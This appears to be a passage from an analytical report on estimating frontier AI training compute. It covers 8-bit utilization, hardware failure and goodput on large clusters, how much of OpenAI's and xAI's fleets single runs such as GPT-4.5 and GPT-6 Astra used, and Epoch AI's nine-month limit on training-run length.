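| Parameters and attention between all pairs | 432 | 43.7% | 21.8% |

All three rows describe the same chips working at the same speed. DeepSeek reported the last two values relative to the 16-bit peak, although most of the arithmetic was 8-bit. A forecaster who uses this paper's 43.7% and compares the result with totals calculated from parameters and tokens will overstate the run by 26%.

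Mixing precisions is still the more serious error. Multiplying an H100's 8-bit peak by an MFU of 30–40%, the range many forecasters assume, gives 594 to 792 TFLOP/s, which is 1.7 to 2.3 times what DeepSeek achieved (an overestimate of 0.24 to 0.36 in base-10 logarithms). Multiplying the 16-bit peak by an MFU of 35% gives almost exactly the throughput DeepSeek-V3 achieved, even though it was an 8-bit run.

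Halving the precision didn't double the speed, because only part of the work ran in the chips' 8-bit mode. DeepSeek used it for the large matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers but kept attention, normalization, the output layer and several other operations at higher precision. Its H800s also summed the 8-bit products with too little precision, so the software had to move partial sums to a slower part of the chip after every 128 elements.

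Faster arithmetic doesn't by itself shorten communication or waiting. Suppose a 16-bit run has an MFU of 40%, so that a 100-second step includes the equivalent of 40 seconds of arithmetic at peak speed. At 8-bit precision, that arithmetic takes 20 seconds. If the other 60 seconds don't change, the step takes 80 seconds, the speedup is only 1.25, and the MFU against the 8-bit peak is 25%. In practice, some of the 60 seconds shrink too. DeepSeek, for example, halved part of its network traffic by sending 8-bit numbers.

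DeepSeek-V3 was also hard to run efficiently. Sending tokens to different experts initially took about as much time as the calculations, and the links inside an H800 server have less than half the bandwidth of those in an H100 server. DeepSeek rearranged the work so that most communication happened during calculation, but this occupied up to 20 of each chip's processing units. Pipeline bubbles also took up 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step. A model with less communication might have reached higher utilization in 8-bit mode, so 17% isn't necessarily a ceiling.

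A benchmark gives some idea of the highest utilization a training run could reach. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports solving a very large system of linear equations on 768 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic where possible. The full calculation ran at 442 TFLOP/s per chip, or 22% of the 8-bit peak. The main matrix factorization, measured separately, ran at 702 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35%. The workload differs from training a language model, but it consists largely of the dense matrix arithmetic that suits these chips best. A projection that assumes 40% of the 8-bit peak for an H100 cluster therefore assumes higher utilization over a whole training run than this benchmark reached in its fastest phase.

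Newer chips may achieve higher MFU in 8-bit training. DeepSeek asked chip makers for hardware support for scaling small blocks of 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell generation has. That should remove some of the overhead, but not the time spent on communication. Neither the Llama 3 paper nor the DeepSeek-V3 paper reports a measured MFU for 8-bit training on Blackwell.

### Utilization after pretraining

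Both models' MFU values come from pretraining, and utilization can fall sharply in later stages. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports MFU, relative to the 16-bit peak, for each stage of training a small Italian mixture-of-experts model on up to 512 A100s.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Average MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% |
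| Mid-training (selected data, including reasoning) | 12,000 | 8% |
| Post-training | 4,000 | below 10% |

Longer texts made it harder to divide the work among the GPUs. In mid-training, the data processing and masking methods added overhead, which the developers accepted because the methods helped the model learn. Post-training involved small batches, frequent pauses for evaluation, and text generation, all of which left GPUs underused.

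Post-training's lower MFU had little effect on EngGPT2's overall average, because pretraining took 93% of the GPU-hours. The average MFU over all four stages was about 20%. If the developers had divided their GPU-hours equally between pretraining at 21% and post-training at 8%, the average would have been 14.5%, and applying the pretraining MFU to both stages would have overstated total FLOP by 45%.

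EngGPT2 was a small project on older chips, and even its pretraining MFU was half of Llama 3's, so the direction of the change in MFU is more informative than the percentages.

Reinforcement learning should show the same pattern. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, and for each new token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. As a result, memory speed often limits generation, and much of the chips' arithmetic capacity stays idle. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls generation speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

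Measurements from large runs would be more useful than this general argument, but the published figures for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 don't include MFU for reinforcement learning. Meta's MFU values cover only pretraining, and its post-training used a simpler method than reinforcement learning, one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. DeepSeek reports 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, less than 0.2% of the total, but no utilization. In a hypothetical reinforcement-learning stage where chips spend 70% of the time generating text at 5% MFU and 30% updating the model at 35%, the average MFU is 14%. Applying a pretraining MFU of 35% to that stage would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

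### How often a larger cluster would fail

Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 chips, that is one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years of operation by a single chip. Because a training run stops if any of its chips does, interruptions become more frequent as the cluster grows. If the failure rate per chip stays constant, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes, and a run on 300,000 chips about every 10 minutes. Lablup's report cites a separate estimate of about 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

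Other clusters have had quite different failure rates. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects figures for two 2022 models, BLOOM and Meta's OPT. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta. Lablup counted 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s. ByteDance's two production runs each used 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation. One trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and had 155 unplanned incidents in about three months. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model and had 94 in about one month.

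| Run or cluster | Chips | Time between failures | Chip-hours per failure | Scaled to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 | 5 minutes |
| OPT | 992 | 8.4 hours | 8,000 | 5 minutes |
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 32,000–65,000 | 19–39 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 3.2 days | 39,000 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
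| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 7.7 hours | 74,000 | 44 minutes |
| ByteDance, dense | 9,600 | 13.9 hours | 134,000 | 80 minutes |

The highest and lowest rates per chip differ by a factor of about 16. Some of that difference comes from definitions; for example, BLOOM's figure includes only GPU failures, while ByteDance's includes faulty code. But the rates for the two ByteDance runs differed by almost a factor of two, even though the runs used the same cluster and definitions. ByteDance attributes this to the many custom optimizations in mixture-of-experts training, which introduce additional bugs.

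Assuming a constant failure rate per chip is also too simple. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, so removing a few bad machines can greatly improve a cluster. Operators of new clusters haven't had time to find those machines. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), about a family of models trained on a brand-new Spanish supercomputer, mentions a higher likelihood of faulty GPUs as one of the drawbacks. This matters for announced sites because developers usually want to start training as soon as the chips arrive. Reliability doesn't always improve with age, though, and ByteDance saw failures become more frequent late in its runs.

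### What each failure costs

Developers regularly save a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, to limit the work lost in a failure. After a failure, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since. More frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but interrupt training more often, so the best interval balances the two.

Suppose that saving a checkpoint stops training for *c* seconds, that the run saves one every *t* seconds, and that failures come every *M* seconds on average. Saving takes up a fraction *c/t* of the time. A failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints on average, so repeated work takes up *t/2M*. The sum is smallest when *t* = √(2*cM*), and it then equals √(2*c/M*). Each failure also costs the time needed to find the fault and restart, which gives:

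**lost fraction ≈ √(2 × checkpoint time ÷ time between failures) + restart time ÷ time between failures**

ByteDance's tests supply realistic inputs. With widely used software, saving a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs stopped training for 13 seconds. Stopping the whole job and putting it back in the queue took 768 seconds. On 100,000 chips with Llama 3's failure rate, failures come every 1,824 seconds:

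- checkpoints and repeated work: √(2 × 13 ÷ 1,824) = 12%
- restarts: 768 ÷ 1,824 = 42%
- total lost: 54%, for a goodput of 46%

The best interval between checkpoints in this example is just over three and a half minutes. The formula is an approximation that works best when losses are small, so the 54% is rough, but a cluster run this way would clearly waste about half its time.

ByteDance's own system loses much less time. It cuts the checkpoint stall to 0.02 seconds, and for a typical GPU error it takes about 30 seconds or less to detect the problem and 93 seconds to isolate the machine and restart. The table compares the ordinary method with a system that has a 0.02-second stall and a two-minute restart, again at Llama 3's failure rate.

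| Chips | Time between failures | Lost with ordinary recovery | Lost with fast recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 12% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 54% | 7% |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | no progress possible | 21% |

The 12% loss in the first row is slightly higher than Meta's actual loss of under 10%, which suggests that the formula and inputs are reasonable. On 300,000 chips, an ordinary restart would take longer than the average time until the next failure. Restarts account for more of the loss as clusters grow, because the share of time lost to them rises in proportion to the number of chips, while the share lost to checkpoints rises only with the square root of that number. With fast recovery on 100,000 chips, restarts cause nearly all of the loss.

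### Spare machines and fast restarts

Most of ByteDance's improvement comes from preparing for failures. It keeps a few spare machines switched on, tested and loaded with the training software, so that one can replace a failed machine without a new request to the scheduling system. Four spares are enough for a 1,024-machine job in 99% of cases. Lablup's much smaller cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve. The chips in spare machines work but don't train the model, so a forecaster should leave them out of the run's chip count. At ByteDance's ratio, this reduces the count by only 0.4%.

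If ByteDance can't quickly tell which machine is at fault, it removes a whole group of eight, although usually only one or two are faulty, and examines them while training continues. It keeps checkpoints in the memory of other machines, outside the group likely to fail together, so the restarted job doesn't have to fetch terabytes from remote storage. When engineers want to change the code, the system restarts the software on the same machines. This took 65 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, compared with 768 seconds for a full restart. It took 46 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, so the time grows slowly with the size of the job.

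Small clusters can manage without any of this. Lablup's automatic retries succeeded in a third of cases, and those jobs resumed after a median of 1.9 hours. With failures more than three days apart, a 1.9-hour delay wastes about 2% of the time. A 100,000-chip run would have three or four more failures during those 1.9 hours.

ByteDance reports that productive training made up as much as 97% of elapsed time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, compared with 90% for Meta. An earlier run in the 2024 survey had a goodput of only 44%, because it took 57 days when its measured speed implied about 25. ByteDance's 3% loss is still larger than the two-minute restart time would suggest. Over three months it amounts to about 65 hours, or 22 minutes for each of the run's 175 incidents, which include planned code changes.

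The average is high because some faults are hard to find. A typical GPU error took a minute and a half to resolve, but errors that corrupted the calculation without stopping it took 71 minutes on average. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of the GPUs that silently produce wrong results, so ByteDance has to run more tests to find the rest.

If incidents on 100,000 chips were as frequent per chip as in ByteDance's dense run and still took 22 minutes each, the loss would grow from 3% to about 31%. The actual loss would be somewhat lower, because code changes and software bugs don't increase with the number of chips. To keep the loss at 7% at the same failure rate, a developer would have to cut the average time lost per incident, including the obscure ones, to about five minutes. Plausible values for goodput at this scale therefore range from about 70% to 93%. Using one end of this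 range instead of the other changes projected training compute by a factor of 1.3, which is less than the factor of 1.7 to 2.3 from pairing an H100's 8-bit peak with a 16-bit MFU.

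## OpenAI and xAI: how much of a developer's compute goes to one run

The next factor in the formula is the allocation share, and a single run can have several at once. One example is GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVL72 systems. The run used roughly 100,000 chips, or 253,000 H100e. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took Huang's figure of 100,000 to mean server racks, which can't be right, because that many racks of 72 chips each would hold 18 million H100e, about 18 times what the Abilene site had in late November.

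If Abilene had only those 100,000 chips in service when the run began, the run took 100% of the site. The same run would take 25% of the 1.02 million H100e there in November. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet, meaning all the capacity it rents from cloud companies, had reached 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, after roughly quadrupling in each of the two previous years. At that growth rate, the fleet would have passed 2.5 million in early April 2026, when the run would have taken 10% of it.

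A forecast needs the site share if it starts from one site, and the fleet share if it starts from a company's whole fleet, as the compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario does.

### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

Some of the best evidence on fleet shares is financial. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents that the company had shown to investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, which brings the total to $6.8 billion. It combined training and research into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

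Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had spent on final training runs, the runs that directly produced the models it released between April 2024 and March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which there was better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP:

| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low estimate (10th percentile) | High estimate (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
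| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric means of the ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of about $390 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the total for all of OpenAI's final runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending, or about $480 million.

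| Use of compute in 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |

Other R&D includes experiments, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Its size depends on the two-year assumption. Taking the $1 billion research charge at face value would raise the final runs' share of R&D from 9.6% to 12%, while spreading it over four years would lower the share to 7%. The investor documents date from September 2024, so some of the year's figures were projections. The documents also presumably leave out what Microsoft spends on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

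Financial figures that came out later are consistent with the reconstruction. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and had a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion. As expected, these exceed Epoch AI's compute estimates of $5 billion and $1.8 billion, because both categories include more than compute.

OpenAI's low share of spending on final runs isn't unusual. Denain and Wu found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or 12.2% at MiniMax without its Hailuo video models. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If OpenAI's final runs had an MFU of 35% and the rest of its R&D averaged 20%, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would have produced 16% of the R&D FLOP.

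### GPT-4.5's share of the fleet

A run that lasts only part of a year occupies more of the fleet while it is running than its share of annual spending suggests:

**fleet share during the run ≈ share of the year's compute ÷ fraction of the year the run lasts**

GPT-4.5's training run cost $390 million, or 5.8% of the $6.8 billion, and lasted 122 days, a third of the year. It therefore used about 17% of OpenAI's hardware while it ran.

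OpenAI has also disclosed its total power capacity at the end of each year, which gives a second way to calculate the share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts each year's added gigawatts into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the other reading implies a surprisingly small fleet at the end of 2025, just over a million H100e.

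The table compares the results with the hardware used in OpenAI's largest documented runs.

| End of year | Capacity | Fleet (H100e) | Run | Hardware in the run (H100e) | Share of year-end fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | GPT-4 | about 8,000 | 8% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | GPT-4.5 | about 63,000 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | GPT-6 Astra | about 253,000 | 15% |

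The GPT-4 row is based on leaked data from SemiAnalysis, cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, showing about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100.

The real shares varied more than those in the last column, because none of these runs took place at the end of the year shown. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. The fleet must have been smaller then than at the end of the year, so GPT-4's real share was higher than 8%. GPT-4.5 probably ran from May to September 2024. Interpolating between the year-end figures gives a fleet of about 200,000 H100e in mid-2024. GPT-4.5 used 32% of that, or 20% to 50% across Epoch AI's range of cluster sizes. Astra's share was probably below 15%,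 since the fleet kept growing in 2026. It would be 10% if the run was in April and 7% if it was in July.

For GPT-4.5, the spending method gives 17% and the power method gives 32%. The estimates differ because $6.8 billion at $2.12 per hour would rent 365,000 H100s for the whole year, far more than the power figures allow for in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates of the fleet at the end of 2024 show a similar gap, with 506,000 H100e from its spending model and 384,000 from its power model. Epoch AI prefers the power model, which needs fewer assumptions, and the two models give nearly the same figure for the end of 2025.

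GPT-4.5's training compute, calculated from the same inputs, is about 2e26 FLOP, which is what 63,000 H100s produce in 122 days at 16-bit precision, 35% MFU and 90% goodput.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

Until GPT-5, each GPT model had used more training compute than the one before. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that its final run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was still on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year, and its fleet had probably reached 800,000 H100e by mid-2025. GPT-4.5's cluster would have been 8% of that fleet.

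Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for compute. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, the further training that follows it. Around September 2024, new post-training methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. (The $200 million is only about half of what the cluster estimate implies for GPT-4.5.)

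OpenAI didn't use the new methods on GPT-4.5 itself, or keep post-training a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training was hard to scale up quickly. It takes many experiments, which are slower on large models, and high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for users, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

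Even the larger fleet might have been too small for a GPT-5 that followed the historical pattern, in which each whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times the compute of the last. Transformer puts such a run at 1e27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. The run would have used around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" given OpenAI's other uses for them. If anything, half is too low, since finishing in 90 days would take 413,000 H100s at the MFU and goodput assumed above for GPT-4.5.

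Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. Tripling it after that would double the compute of the whole run. The gains available from small amounts of post-training compute would then run out, and with large new clusters arriving, GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI said this forecast could be wrong if training data or tasks for reinforcement learning ran short.

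### GPT-6 Astra as a test

The prediction appears to have come true. Axios reported that OpenAI described Astra as its largest-ever training run, and Brockman told Stratechery that it was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no FLOP figure.

The hardware supports OpenAI's description. GPT-4.5's 63,000 chips and 122 days come to 7.7 million H100-days, which Astra's cluster could match in 30 days. The high estimate for GPT-4.5, 100,000 chips for 165 days, would take the cluster 65 days. At the utilization assumed for GPT-4.5, Astra's cluster adds about 2e26 FLOP every 30 days and needs 147 days to reach 1e27 FLOP. Astra doesn't necessarily contradict You, who told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

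It is less clear what OpenAI counts as part of the run. The run may have used all 100,000 GPUs only in some stages. When Stratechery asked whether Astra had been pretrained from scratch, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals. If OpenAI started from an older model, the total depends on whether that model's pretraining counts. OpenAI also said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and their compute could be counted or left out.

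Astra reversed the trend in compute but apparently not in the share of OpenAI's fleet that goes to one run. Between mid-2024 and April 2026, the hardware in OpenAI's largest run grew about fourfold, while the fleet grew more than twelvefold. By the power method, the largest run's share fell from 32% to 10%. The drop is smaller if the starting share was 17%, as the spending method estimates. Huang also mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs. If OpenAI's fleet quadruples again in 2026, a single run on all 400,000 would use about 15% of the fleet at the end of the year.

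### Seven models on Colossus 2

Musk said in April 2026 that seven models were training at once on Colossus 2, which he had called a "training cluster" in January. The site then had 220,000 chips, or 556,000 H100e. If xAI had divided them equally, each model would have had about 31,000 chips, or 79,000 H100e, slightly more than the central estimate for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who took "training cluster" to mean that one run would use the whole site would have overstated each model's share by a factor of seven (0.85 in base-10 logarithms).

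If all the chips were training, the largest run had at least a seventh of them, its share in an equal split. It probably had more, because developers often train models of different sizes side by side. With half the site, it would have had 278,000 H100e, slightly more than Astra, and the other six would have averaged 18,000 chips each. The number of models doesn't show the largest run's actual share, or whether xAI gave it more chips as other runs finished.

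xAI also rents out some of its hardware. Its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 615,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Most of what xAI has left for itself is therefore at Colossus 2, and a run's share of the site is now close to its share of the fleet. At OpenAI the two can differ by a factor of ten.

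### What keeps the share low

Inference is the largest competing use of OpenAI's chips. Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, up from 26% in 2024, and R&D took the rest. R&D's share may have been higher. TechSpot reported that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending went to Microsoft. If nearly all of this paid for compute, R&D accounted for about 65% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

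If half of a year's compute goes to R&D and final runs still take 9.6% of R&D compute, as in 2024, then final runs take 4.8% of the year's total. A single 122-day run that used all of that compute would occupy about 14% of the fleet, which is close to the upper end of the estimates for Astra.

User demand doesn't seem to be easing. Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. R&D now also involves a lot of inference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

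OpenAI can respond by dropping products. Brockman told Stratechery that the company had canceled Sora, its video generator, because it was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose its priorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the company needed to concentrate its compute on the next generation of models, according to *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks news about the model. Closing a product frees up chips, but research and other products also need them, so the largest run may get only some of them.

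The failures that interrupt large runs also limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to one run. OpenAI calls large pretraining jobs a "failure amplifier" in a description of its supercomputer network. The same chips could run dozens of smaller experiments with far less disruption.

### Training across several sites

A developer can train one model across several sites, which lets the run use more of its fleet than any one site holds. Transformer describes this as less efficient than training at one site, and the main difficulty is communication. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, each on different data. After every step they have to combine their updates, which come to 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 400 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds to send them, and a step might last only 20 seconds, as DeepSeek-V3's did. At 10 terabits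 per second the transfer takes 1.6 seconds, so a developer with enough fiber between its sites can train across them.

Adding a second site of equal size gives a run 1.7 times as much useful compute even if MFU falls from 35% to 30%, so some loss of efficiency is acceptable. Eassa's post on Nvidia's blog, *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, says that frontier training increasingly needs "scale-across" networking, which links data centers. Nvidia sells this equipment, so the post is weak evidence of how common the practice is. It also says that OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on both Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and GB200 systems. That suggests one model can draw on several clusters, but the post doesn't say which chips were used for training. The announced hardware for the larger models is more concentrated. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and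 the 100,000 GPUs it reported for Astra were all at one site.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the chips that generate attempts at a task don't have to work in lockstep. Each group of chips needs its own copy of the model and sends back text. At one byte per parameter, a copy of the trillion-parameter model takes 20 seconds to send over the 400-gigabit connection. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each take less than a second to send back. A developer could use older chips for this, or chips at distant sites that it doesn't currently need for inference.

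This could raise a run's allocation share considerably without adding much training compute, because generating text uses so little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their article's main text, but only 1–10% in its appendix. Suppose a run already has 250,000 H100e training at 35% MFU, and its developer adds another 250,000 to generate attempts at 5%. The run's allocation share doubles, but its useful FLOP/s rises by only a seventh. Applying the pretraining MFU of 35% to the doubled share would overstate the run's compute by 75%.

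## Epoch AI's nine-month limit: how long a training run lasts

The last factor in the formula is run length. Most of the largest documented runs lasted about three months. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 100 days for a future run, similar to the runs for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok 3. These lengths are approximate, and the Llama 3 405B run may have been closer to 75 days.

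Runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Their training time grew about 1.4x per year (90% confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x). Another Epoch AI estimate, covering 2018 onward, is 1.53x per year. At 1.4x per year, Grok 3's 100 days in early 2025 would become 196 days in early 2027.

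Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because longer runs would no longer be worth it. Its central date for reaching this limit is May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall from about 4.2 times a year to about 2.7 times, unless developers added chips faster.

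### Deriving the limit

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget that has to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting early gives it more time to train. Starting late gives it better chips for the same money and better training methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run that starts *T* years before the deadline then uses chips and methods that are worse than the latest ones by a factor of e^(−*gT*), and what the developer gets out of the run is proportional to:

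**T × e^(−gT)**

The derivative with respect to *T* is e^(−*gT*) × (1 − *gT*), which is zero when *T* = 1/*g*, the length of the longest useful run.

Epoch AI's current estimates are that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute go 3 times as far each year, and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. Together they improve by a factor of 4.05 a year:

- *g* = ln(4.05) = 1.40 per year
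- *T* = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

At these rates, starting a month earlier always lowers quality by about 11%. Extending a run from two months to three increases training time by 50%, which clearly outweighs that loss, but extending it from nine months to ten increases training time by only 11%, which doesn't quite offset it.

The 2022 article put the limit at 14 to 15 months. It used nearly the same rate of improvement for hardware, 1.32 times a year, but a much slower one for algorithms. The best measurement then available was a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or 1.72 times a year, so *g* was 0.281 + 0.541 = 0.822 and *T* was 1.22 years. That measurement came from computer vision, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that some kinds of algorithmic progress had been faster.

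In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Their 90% confidence interval is very wide, at 2 to 22 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside an estimate of 3 times a year and a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The table keeps hardware progress at 1.35 times a year and changes only the algorithmic rate.

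| Algorithmic progress per year | Source of the rate | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 17.7 months |
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 12.1 months |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's central estimate | 8.6 months |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 7.1 months |
| 6 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 5.7 months |
| 64 times | Fast end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 2.7 months |

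Epoch AI's own confidence interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is also soft, because the curve is flat near its peak. At Epoch AI's central rates, a six-month run achieves 94% of what an 8.6-month run would, an 11-month run achieves 97%, and a 90-day run achieves 66%. A developer could therefore choose six months over eleven for minor reasons, even though the longer run uses 1.8 times as many FLOP on the same cluster.

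### What the length does to a projection

The last column below applies each length to the invented 100,000-H100 site from the first section, with all else unchanged. The AI 2027 compute forecast assumes an eleven-month run.

| Run length | Days | Ratio to 90 days | Logarithm | Total for the invented site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0e26 |
| 5.7 months | 175 | 1.94 | +0.29 | 4.0e26 |
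| 8.6 months | 262 | 2.91 | +0.46 | 6.0e26 |
| 11 months | 335 | 3.72 | +0.57 | 7.6e26 |

Two forecasters who agree on everything else can thus differ by a factor of almost four. Choosing 11 months instead of 8.6 changes the projection by a factor of only 1.28.

A run's length and its allocation share aren't independent, though. The invented run's 80,000 chips provide as many chip-days in 262 days as 233,000 chips do in 90 days. A developer with a large fleet may prefer the shorter run, since it can start later and return the chips to other work sooner. A projection that combines the largest plausible share with the longest plausible run assumes that the developer would choose both for the same run.

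### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship program at Epoch AI, compares the model behind this limit with 95 past runs. The longest of them, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That is within all of the published limits except the strictest at the time, 5.4 months.

However, the runs didn't fit the reasoning behind the limits. On average they used GPUs that were two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Developers who were delaying runs to get better hardware should have been using newer GPUs. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, also said they and other researchers don't generally plan around hardware and software progress because it's too hard to predict. The analysis concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't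 describe how developers chose run lengths in the past. Most of those runs were tiny by current standards, and the finding about old chips applies less to OpenAI, which trained GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell systems.

The fit is poor partly because hardware improves in jumps. New chips arrive every one to two years, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. An announced cluster is a stronger exception because its owner has already chosen the chips. Waiting then improves only the methods, so *g* falls to ln(3) and the limit rises to 10.9 months.

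Chips also still have value after a run ends, whereas the model counts their full cost against a single run. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any period, the best strategy under the model would be to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous number. Real training can't be compressed that far, because adding chips eventually stops making it faster. But being able to reuse or rent chips does push developers toward shorter runs on more hardware.

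### Adding chips and changing methods

The calculation also assumes that budgets stay constant, but they have been growing quickly. If they grow by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022, and the developer has to buy all its chips at the start, there is much more reason to wait. With the newer rates for algorithms and hardware, the limit then falls to 4.9 months. Epoch AI leaves budget growth out of its main estimate because it believes developers can add newly acquired chips during a run.

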